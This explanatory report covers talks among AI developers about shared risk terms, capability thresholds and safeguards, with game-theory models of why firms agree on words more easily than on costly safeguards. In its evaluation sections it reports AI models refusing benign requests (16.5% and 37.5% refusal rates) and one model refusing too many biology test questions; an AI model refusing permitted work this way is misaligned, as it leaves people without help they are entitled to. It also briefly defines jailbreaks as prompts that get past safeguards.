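# Industry dialogues among AI companies as a route to shared terms, risk categories and safeguards

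## What industry dialogues are and what they try to align

Industry dialogues among AI companies are repeated talks in which competing developers try to agree on common terms or practices for handling the risks of their models. The companies, a government or another outside party may convene the talks, and any resulting agreements are not legally binding. Most of the talks concern frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and severe risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. The main standing venue is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that four leading developers founded in 2023.

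AI companies hold these talks partly because each one writes its own safety policy in its own vocabulary. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set capability thresholds (levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger protection) and tie them to tests and release decisions. Two frameworks from early 2025 show how much the vocabularies could differ.

### One label with two meanings

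In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "High" is a level of capability. A model reaches it in biology if it can give novices, people with only a basic technical background, enough help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may still release the model once it has safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. The model is still rated High, because the safeguards limit what users can get from it without reducing its underlying ability.

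Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) used the same label, High, for models it marked "Do not release". A High model gave significant help towards a "threat scenario", Meta's term for a described route to catastrophe, but did not enable anyone to complete one. Only a core research team could use the model until mitigations reduced the risk to "moderate", the level at which Meta could release it.

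So if both firms had announced a High model in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's might have been on sale while Meta's remained unreleased. OpenAI later wrote that its models were approaching High in biology by June 2025. The two firms also defined the levels differently. OpenAI rates a model High if it could take a novice all the way to making a known weapon. Meta's High excluded any model that enabled a whole scenario, so Meta could have rated the same model Critical if the weapon matched a scenario on its list and Meta found no way to mitigate the risk.

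Each definition was itself ambiguous. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic writing as ailabwatch could not tell whether OpenAI's biology threshold meant enabling 0.01% of novices or 100%. Meta classed a model as Critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a scenario. The Center for AI Policy asked in *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* whether a model would still count if a rival's model or a small group of human experts could do the same.

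The differences between companies' labels can be overstated. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), found that the published frameworks typically contained slight variations on one core biology threshold. However, the Forum depends on fees from some of the firms it compared, and an outsider reading a release announcement sees the label but not necessarily the threshold it refers to.

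Meta has since brought its use of "High" close to OpenAI's. In the second version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the label describes the model before any safeguards and carries the instruction "Deploy with mitigations". The two firms still differ on "Critical". Both make further development conditional on safeguards, but OpenAI's default is to halt until it has specified them, while Meta's heading is "Develop with mitigations".

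Even when two firms use a label the same way, it conveys little about how capable a model is. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the company's new model with several rivals' models on the same tests. Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on VCT, a biology test, at 52.0 and 52.1, but 0.8 and 14.8 on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Meta could not rule out that its model had reached High in cybersecurity before safeguards, and readers could not have told from that label how far it trailed GPT-5.5. Side-by-side scores are more informative, though Meta had to leave Anthropic's Claude out of the biology comparison because Claude refused too many of the questions.

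### Words, categories and conduct

Meta's revised High looks like a case of soft convergence, in which firms' terms, categories and practices become more alike without a legal duty. This can happen without talks between firms. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its own criteria for which risks to track, and the two lists are nearly the same. Both companies require that the harm be plausible, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and OpenAI adds that it must be measurable. OpenAI also names the Forum among its sources of feedback. Firms can converge by reading each other's documents, by talking, or because a government asks them all for the same thing, and their documents may look much alike whichever route they take.

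When firms agree on words, they produce a lexicon, a list of terms with fixed meanings. "Frontier model" itself needs a fixed meaning, because its definitions differ. The commitments that seven firms made at the White House in July 2023 covered models more powerful than any then on release. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes the commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 as covering models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Forum began with a definition close to the White House one, judging by the copy of its founding announcement on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. It later widened the term to any general-purpose model that outperforms everything in wide use for at least 12 months. Legislators use the amount of training computation instead. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the threshold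 at 10²⁵ floating-point operations in EU law and 10²⁶ in California and New York, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ exceeds only the EU threshold.

When companies agree on categories, they produce a risk taxonomy, a scheme for sorting possible harms, tests or safeguards under named headings. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, sort the information they exchange into vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) counts as a vulnerability, and an ability to help with chemical weapons counts as a capability of concern.

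Conduct is harder to align because it places burdens on companies. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to lower a risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens or a rule on who may copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Filters also block harmless users. In one of Meta's tests, Muse Spark 1.1 refused 16.5% of benign requests and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 37.5%. Assurance is evidence that a safeguard exists and works. Someone outside the team responsible usually checks it, so the company must also give that person access. A soft norm is conduct of this kind that firms come to expect of one another with no legal penalty behind it.

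Two companies can share every definition and still protect their models very differently. They can also take similar precautions while using different terms. OpenAI and Meta may have done this in 2025, since each had promised not to release a dangerous model without protections.

### Who convenes the talks

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a standing industry body that works year-round. It is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the US tax category for trade associations. The FMF's *Our mission* describes an operating board of representatives from member firms, an advisory board for academics and civil society, and a rule against lobbying. The FMF publishes issue briefs, technical reports and comments on government proposals, none of which bind its members. It also runs workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, AI security and company frameworks.

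China's counterpart, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, is a consortium that has closer ties to the state. The industry ministry guides it, and its texts can foreshadow law. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, traces Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations that the alliance's working groups made in 2019 and 2020.

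A working group among a few firms can move faster, since its members choose one another. It can issue a joint draft or a shared test, though everyone else is free to ignore it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a more permanent group, a standards body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Closed meetings among rivals are legally risky because antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and a pact to hold back products could look like one. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #188*, read the White House accord of September 2026 as permission for the labs to meet and agree on safety standards.

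Governments can invite people the firms would not. Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, counted representatives of 20 countries at the Seoul meeting, along with the European Commission, the United Nations, academics, civil groups and the large AI companies. Governments at such a summit issue texts in their own names, and in Seoul the companies signed a separate document. Leaders there agreed to a declaration with an annex, and ministers agreed to a separate statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the ministers' statement, 27 nations committed to developing shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

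Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, argues that people at broad summits conflate distinct categories of risk, so that someone worried about biased algorithms and someone worried about catastrophe both discuss "AI safety" without addressing the same problem. He proposes keeping the summits and adding narrow dialogues on single problems, where consensus should come more easily, then building up from those. He gives no example of this approach having worked.

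Formal standards committees are the slowest venue and have the strictest procedure. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI whose members are national standards bodies. Company engineers do much of the drafting, but they sit as delegates of their country's body, and the national bodies vote. The committee can issue international standards, such as ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which sets requirements for managing AI inside an organisation. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

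### What firms promised in 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, as the law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), reported. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The firms promised to:

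- test new models with internal and external red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- share information on risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights against theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models;
- give priority to research on societal risks;
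- build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first promise included a short list of risk categories for red teams to examine: biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias. The second included a promise to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards. In *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), ANSI, the American member of ISO, highlighted a pledge to work with standards-setting bodies. In the text of the commitments, that pledge concerns only ways of telling AI-made media from human-made media.

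The text requires tests and reports, but no firm promised to withhold a model, whatever the results. Promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than the leading systems of that summer, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they excluded products already on sale. The firms intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

Later the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, the forum their second commitment called for. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* lists these four companies as the Forum's founders. Amazon and Meta joined afterwards, giving the Forum six members by June 2025.

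The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a firm to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The firm must also publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support outside evaluations and independent research. It must have review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a deployment, though it can meet this condition without ever having delayed one. Members commit to taking part in the Forum's work and to funding it for at least three years.

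The Seoul commitments went further in setting out how companies should act. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, measure its models' risks before and during deployment, and define thresholds for "intolerable" risk. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, each also promised not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds those thresholds.

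But the Seoul commitments left each firm to set its own thresholds, which is partly why the two definitions of "High" conflict. Meta said it wrote its February 2025 framework in line with the commitments. The commitments therefore gave outsiders more documents to compare, but these documents use a wider range of terms.

Only one Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments. Seven months later, in December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments under the industry alliance. Singer found that the Chinese text makes similar promises on red-teaming and transparency, some in identical language, and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired it. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models. The Seoul text centres on red lines and what a firm does when a model crosses one, which Singer considers a substantive difference.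 The Chinese text does not clearly include that promise, the most demanding one in the Seoul text.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can identify which agreements rival firms have reason to keep, though AI firms may not behave as the models predict. Industry bodies' publications show what their members were willing to publish jointly. Comparing company documents, such as Meta's and OpenAI's, shows whether their wording has grown more similar, but not why, or whether the companies changed their behaviour to match. Audits and certificates give more direct evidence of behaviour, depending on how much the auditor is allowed to see.

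Older industries have longer records than AI. Case histories can trace how a voluntary scheme took hold or failed, along with the accidents and threats of regulation around it, but historians tend to write about the famous schemes. Statistical studies can follow many firms and compare those that joined a scheme with those that stayed out. It is often hard to tell whether the scheme caused any difference, because the firms that joined may already have been more careful.

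The most direct evidence is what AI companies did once a promise became burdensome. This evidence covers only a few firms and a few years, but it began to accumulate early. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from the month before, which found that three of four developers that had agreed in 2023 to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release had yet to provide access.

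## Theory: why firms can agree on words more easily than on safeguards

AI firms signed new shared texts in 2024 while some had yet to carry out promises they made in 2023. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers one explanation. A firm usually gains nothing by abandoning a common word it has adopted, but it can gain by quietly dropping an expensive safeguard it has promised while its rivals keep theirs.

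### Choosing a common term

Suppose two firms have different names, A and B, for the same level of model ability. Each firm gets 3 points if both use its favourite name, 2 if both use the rival's and 0 if they use different names. Firm 1 prefers A, and its payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm 2 uses A | Firm 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

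Once both firms use A, Firm 2 would fall from 2 points to 0 by going back to B on its own. If they settle on B instead, Firm 1 would lose the same amount by going back to A. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone, so no one has to enforce the agreement.

Economists call this a coordination game with rival favourites, or the "battle of the sexes". *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) uses it to model technical standards such as file formats and modem protocols. The paper traces the extra point for winning to several sources, including products a firm has already built around its own design and a head start in using it. An AI company that has written its tests and release rules around its own risk levels has similar reasons to want others to adopt them.

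Talks are useful here even though they bind no one. If the firms choose without talking, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks its own favourite 60% of the time. They match only 48% of the time and average 1.2 points each, which is less than the 2 points a firm gets by accepting the other's favourite. If they meet and toss a coin to decide which favourite to use, they average 2.5 each.

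The weak point in applying this game to AI is the assumption that firms get zero points when their terms differ. A file format that nobody else can read is nearly useless, but OpenAI and Meta used "High" in conflicting senses in 2025 and both carried on. Suppose a firm that keeps its favourite term gets 2.5 points even when its rival uses another. Firm 2 would then abandon A, which gives it only 2 points, and each firm would end up with its own vocabulary. Mismatched risk labels hurt regulators, customers and researchers most, and they are not players in the game.

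Outsiders can change the payoffs by imposing a standard. Farrell and Simcoe describe large customers and governments doing this, as when Wal-Mart committed to one specification for radio-frequency tags. A regulator that accepted risk reports in only one format would have a similar effect. Another solution is a converter, which for risk labels could be a table matching each firm's levels to the others'. Firms could then keep their own terms, but a good table would also make the mismatch less of a problem and so reduce the pressure to agree.

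### Why committees are slow

When two firms both want the 3 points, each may hold out for its own term. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared two ways of settling such a dispute: a committee, where firms negotiate before anyone commits, and a market, where each firm commits on its own and they coordinate if one moves first and the others follow. The committee was slower but more likely to reach agreement, and it did better overall even allowing for the value of speed. Firms did better still when they could both negotiate and commit unilaterally. Meta's later shift towards OpenAI's sense of "High" looks more like following a leader than like a committee decision.

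Committees take longer to agree when the winner stands to gain more. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, modelled a body in which every member must accept a proposal before it becomes the standard. In this model, some delay is useful because proposals improve while members argue. Delay becomes excessive when winning brings private benefits and members cannot easily compensate the losers. Standards bodies often restrict payments among rivals because of antitrust concerns, which makes compensation harder.

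Simcoe tested the model on proposals submitted between 1993 and 2003, as the internet was becoming a business, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. He compared standards with documents that went through the same review but did not carry the body's endorsement, so members had little reason to block them. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to a standard relative to the comparison documents. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight extra months.

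The size of the effect is uncertain. Simcoe's alternative estimates ranged from about 4 to 12 days of delay per point, though the published version (2012) still reports a link between commercial conflict and delay. AI firms may also have less reason to settle arguments over risk labels than internet engineers did, because the engineers had to make their products work together.

If Simcoe's result carries over, AI firms should agree fastest on terms that have few consequences. A definition of "frontier model" in a voluntary glossary has little effect on a firm, but firms have good reason to fight over the same definition in a statute, where it decides which of them have legal duties. Committees can avoid such fights by starting early, before firms have built products around rival designs. However, Farrell and Simcoe note that companies contribute little when they see no commercial opportunity,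 so early work depends heavily on universities and government laboratories.

Committees also escape deadlock by agreeing on less. Farrell and Simcoe describe incomplete standards that fix the parts where compromise is possible and leave the rest to each vendor. The Seoul commitments similarly left each firm to set its own thresholds. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) also found that a neutral party could improve matters by breaking deadlocks, even if it did not know which proposal was better.

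Firms may also choose between committees. Farrell and Simcoe recount a model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which the sponsor of a technology picks the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users. An AI company has the same choice if it can take its definitions to the Frontier Model Forum, to a smaller group of rivals, or to an international committee.

### Paying for a safeguard

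Suppose two firms have promised a costly safeguard, such as delaying each release until outside testers have finished. If both keep the promise, each earns 3 points per period. If only one keeps it, that firm earns nothing and the other earns 5. If neither keeps it, each earns 1.

| | Firm 2 keeps the safeguard | Firm 2 drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 keeps the safeguard** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm 1 drops it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

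This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by dropping the safeguard, getting 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps it and 1 instead of 0 if the rival drops it. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would earn if both kept it. If they make this choice only once, talking changes nothing, because a firm that intends to cheat would make the same promise as an honest one.

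Firms that face each other repeatedly can punish cheating. Suppose each firm keeps its safeguard until it notices a breach and then drops its own permanently. The calculation uses these quantities:

- T = 5, the temptation payoff from cheating on an honest rival;
- R = 3, the reward when both cooperate;
- P = 1, the payoff when both cheat;
- d, the discount factor, or what a point next period is worth today (0.9 means 90% of its value);
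- k, the number of periods in which the cheat earns T before the rival notices and responds.

An honest firm earns R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A cheat earns T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − dᵏ) + P·dᵏ]/(1 − d). Honesty pays at least as well if

R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + P·dᵏ,

which rearranges to

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the rival notices after one period, cooperation requires d to be at least 0.5. If the rival takes four periods to notice, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84. The table also shows what happens if T rises to 9, as it might if the first firm to release a model could take most of the market.

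| Periods before the rival notices (k) | Minimum d when T = 5 | Minimum d when T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain because a firm that cheats collects the higher payoff for longer and gives less weight to a more distant punishment. Faster detection can therefore make up for impatience. Two firms with d = 0.7 can sustain the safeguard if they notice cheating after one period, but not if it takes two, because 0.7² is 0.49, which is too low. The main theoretical case for assurance is that an outside inspector who finds a missing safeguard within weeks shortens the detection delay, k.

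Even patient firms may fail to cooperate. If each expects the other to cheat, both will, however high d is. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- There are two identical firms, and their payoffs never change.
- A safeguard is either in place or absent.
- Firms eventually notice every breach and never accuse an honest rival.
- Nobody knows in advance which period will be the last.

The discount factor d also includes the chance that the competition continues into the next period, and AI firms may expect it to end. Suppose a firm values next year's profits at 95% of this year's but sees a 30% chance that one company will have won by then. Its d is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, and a two-year delay in detection is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

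Punishing a company that omits a safeguard is also difficult, because rivals do it by dropping their own, which puts the public at greater risk. A company that cares about safety might refuse to do this, so a company that expects its rivals to refuse has less to fear from cheating.

Some safeguards do not create this dilemma. A company that protects its model weights from theft is also protecting its own investment, so it may want good security whatever its rivals do. The dilemma arises when a firm bears the cost of a safeguard that mostly benefits outsiders, as when a delayed release prevents harm to people who are not its customers. Simcoe draws a related distinction between compatibility standards, which are self-enforcing once firms agree, and shared resources that overuse can spoil, whose users must keep monitoring one another after they agree.

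### Clubs that sell reputation

A voluntary programme can punish a member that breaks its rules without other members dropping their safeguards. Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski, political scientists who study environmental programmes, treat voluntary programmes as clubs. Members accept duties beyond what the law requires, and in return they share a reputation for good conduct that customers and regulators value. Each member can benefit from this reputation without leaving less for the others, and the club can deny it to firms that don't join.

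The repeated-game calculation works here with small changes. Suppose membership is worth v per period and the required safeguards cost c. An honest member earns v − c per period. A cheat earns v for k periods, until the club expels it, and nothing afterwards. Honesty is the better choice if dᵏ ≥ c/v. If membership is worth twice what the safeguards cost, the threshold for d is again 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.84 for k = 4. But the punishment now affects only the cheat, and the remaining members can keep their safeguards.

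The club has to decide how strict to make its rules. Stricter rules give outsiders more reason to value membership but make it more burdensome, so fewer firms join. The Frontier Model Forum's condition on review processes is fairly lenient, because a firm can meet it without ever delaying a deployment.

Club theory works less well when outsiders cannot judge what members do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect customers to have little accurate information about how safe a complex AI system is. Customers may then reward companies for membership whether or not their safeguards work. A scandal at one member can also damage the other members' reputations if outsiders cannot tell them apart.

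Expulsion may be a weak threat in an industry with few leading firms. A club that expels one of them loses that firm's fees and expertise, along with much of its own claim to represent the industry. The expelled firm can still sell its models, and customers who want the most capable model may not care about the expulsion. So v in the formula is small for the firms whose safeguards matter most.

### Self-regulation that forestalls law

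Firms may also adopt safeguards to make legislation less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats political action as a kind of market entry. Consumers can enter politics to demand a law, but organising takes effort, so firms can deter them by offering enough voluntary restraint that a law is no longer worth the effort.

For example, suppose a law would be worth 10 points to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4. They would gain 6 overall, so they campaign. If firms voluntarily provide safeguards worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the cost of campaigning. Firms can therefore prevent the campaign by providing slightly more than 6. Consumers are then about as well off as after a successful campaign, but with weaker safeguards than the law would have given them. If campaigning costs 8, firms need to provide only slightly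 more than 2. Voluntary safeguards should therefore be strongest where campaigning costs the public least, and Maxwell and colleagues report evidence from toxic releases that firms do respond to the threat of regulation.

This restraint poses the same dilemma as any other costly safeguard. If legislators wait because one AI company has taken precautions, its rivals escape the law too, so each company would prefer that the others take the precautions. An industry body can help divide the cost, but it still has to deal with members who cheat.

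A promise made to avoid a law may also be least reliable once firms have avoided it, unless customers reward them for keeping the promise or government can credibly revive the threat. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied self-regulation in European environmental policy under the "shadow of hierarchy", the threat that government will step in if private arrangements fail. They found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves, but that the threat behind their commitments was weak once they had avoided the law. They also found that differences in market incentives explained why one of the two sectors they studied performed better than the other.

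Consumers may also overestimate how much the safeguards are worth. In the example above, safeguards worth 3 would head off the campaign if consumers believed they were worth 7. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the American Political Science Review, reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules. The experiments concerned environmental regulation, and people may react differently to AI risks that they find harder to picture.

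The effect was strongest when the whole industry took part. This conflicts with the logic of clubs, in which membership is valuable because some firms lack it. An AI industry body that wants to forestall legislation has reason to admit every company, even if that means lowering its requirements, while one that offers its members a better reputation has reason to stay selective.

### Racing to build AI

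*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more winning depends on high capability rather than low safety.

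Teams also want different things. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds its AI successfully. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety (s) raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity. The cut also raises the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance when s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and face 80%. Halving enmity removes the risk for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five.

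Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give these risks:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team can see how close its rival is and cuts safety if the gap is small. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, publishing everyone's capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

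The case for openness in industry talks depends on what firms share. Information about safeguards helps in the repeated dilemma because it exposes cheating, but information about capabilities can encourage firms in the race to cut corners. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information on "capabilities of concern", which could help them prepare defences but could also show them how close their rivals are. Evidence that a safeguard works carries less of this risk, although it can be hard to provide without revealing something about the model. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

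The model leaves out much of the real industry. It has one finish line, so no team can punish another afterwards, and a team that loses cannot try again with its next product. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which firms compete repeatedly. They note that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. But if firms expect progress to be very rapid, they may behave as if they were competing only once.

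### When cooperation is feasible

Askell and colleagues ask what would make a firm willing to develop AI responsibly while relying on others to do the same. They identify five factors:

- High trust: the firm thinks its rivals are likely to cooperate.
- Shared upside: everyone gains a lot from cooperating.
- Low exposure: a firm loses little if it cooperates and its rivals do not.
- Low advantage: a firm gains little by cheating on rivals that cooperate.
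- Shared downside: everyone suffers if nobody cooperates.

All three authors, who gave OpenAI as their affiliation, assume that many AI companies would prefer safer development if competition allowed it. Most of their argument still treats firms as if they cared only about profit, so it does not depend entirely on the companies' good intentions. They point to the pharmaceutical industry, where speed is also valuable but regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive.

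Talks mainly affect trust, and trust helps only when a firm does better by cooperating with an honest rival than by cheating. In the one-shot dilemma above, a firm does better by cheating even if it is certain that its rival is honest. Suppose instead that a liability rule takes 3 points from a firm that cheats on an honest rival, reducing its payoff from 5 to 2. The firm now does better by cooperating if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to cooperate, so a conversation that raises its estimate from 40% to 60% changes its decision.

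Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose d = 0.9 and the rival either is honest until it notices cheating or cheats from the start. If firms notice cheating after one period, keeping the safeguard is worth 30 points against an honest rival and 9 against a cheat, while dropping it is worth 14 and 10. The firm should keep the safeguard if it thinks its rival has more than about a 6% chance of being honest. If detection takes four periods, the required chance rises to about 36%. Reliable monitoring therefore reduces how much the firms need to trust each other.

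Askell and colleagues argue that close competition makes cooperation on safety harder, because a firm with a rival just behind it has more to gain from skimping on safety. They acknowledge that their model treats cooperation as all or nothing, while real firms can invest a little less in safety or fail to foresee the effects of investing too little.

### When a shared term hides disagreement

A vague agreement can appear to solve the coordination game while making the prisoner's dilemma worse. Suppose two firms promise to pause if a model poses "intolerable" biological risk. One firm takes this to mean that the model could help a few novices make a weapon, and the other that it could help most of them. Both can announce a shared commitment, and outsiders may credit them for it. If the second firm then releases a model that helps a few novices, the first will think the promise has been broken,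 even though the second believes it has complied.

Askell and colleagues recognise that firms cannot easily respond to a breach when an agreement does not clearly define one. If the two firms argue for three periods about whether a release broke the promise, k rises from 1 to 4 and the minimum discount factor from 0.5 to 0.84. Retaliating at once is risky too, because an honest misunderstanding could end the cooperation. Some forgiveness prevents this, but always overlooking one bad period gives a firm that is really cheating an extra period of profit.

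In 2018, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence) before OpenAI did. Askell and colleagues cite the pledge as a response to racing. Rivals could endorse its wording while disagreeing about which projects qualify and what counts as close. For outsiders to be able to enforce it, the pledge would have to name a test, a score and a judge. The firms would then be negotiating over when one of them has to stop, which is much harder to agree on than the wording.

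## Shared terms and risk categories published by industry bodies

Rival firms should find it easier to agree on wording than on conduct. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has published a good deal of shared wording and has gone furthest in biology. Between December 2024 and July 2025, it released four issue briefs on how to test a model for dangerous biological ability, what to report about the tests, how much ability should trigger action, and which safeguards exist. Each brief offers common names and categories but leaves the harder choices to the companies.

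### How a meeting becomes a brief

The biology briefs grew out of bi-monthly meetings between experts from the member firms and outside specialists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). They discussed threat models (accounts of how someone could cause harm), tests, thresholds and safeguards. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page adds that domain experts review biology material before publication, because a paper on how AI could help make a weapon might help someone make one. Neither document explains who writes the drafts or whether a member can block one.

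In 2025 most of the six company representatives on the Forum's board worked on policy or public affairs. The Forum had operating revenue of $3 million that year, so it depends heavily on experts lent by its members.

Researchers outside the Frontier Model Forum have cited its first biology brief in papers on AI evaluation, including a proposed standard for reporting biology tests, but a citation does not show that they have adopted the brief's taxonomy. The Forum also comments directly on US government proposals. Its *Publications* page lists five formal comments, four of them addressed to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidelines, or to its AI centre.

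### Names for biology tests

In its December 2024 taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum sorts biology tests by method and by subject. It describes three main methods:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can repeat on any model.
- In a red-team exercise, people probe one model and adapt their attack as they go.
- A controlled study compares people who have the model with people who have only other tools, such as internet search.

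The subjects are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to carry out laboratory or weapons work without a human doing each step. The Forum further divides hazardous knowledge into six steps towards an attack: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. For example, help with growing an agent in quantity belongs under "build", and a disinformation campaign to worsen panic under "amplification".

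The taxonomy does not specify which tests a company should run, how many steps to cover or what score should cause concern. Its appendix lists 18 public evaluations with their methods. Twelve used benchmarks, six used controlled studies and six used red teams, with some using two methods. The appendix does not give the subject or step each evaluation covered, so readers can't use it to find which parts of an attack are untested. The Forum promised to map threat models onto the taxonomy next to find such gaps.

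The Forum's founding members and several philanthropists financed the AI Safety Fund, which helped pay for the development of VCT, a shared test with 322 questions on practical problems in virology. Meta used VCT to compare Muse Spark 1.1 with rivals' models.

### What to publish about a test

If a company finds that its model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus and publishes the full test, outsiders can check the finding, but would-be attackers also learn which model to use and what to ask. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) addresses this problem by sorting information into three tiers.

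| Tier | Who receives it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, ways of boosting the model's performance |
| 3 | The developer and others responsible for managing the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

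The brief lists 18 kinds of information and marks eight, including the main findings, whose tier may change with the results. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. Outsiders could therefore learn least about the most dangerous models. Safety is a real reason to withhold these details, but a company could also use it as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results, and readers would have trouble telling which had happened.

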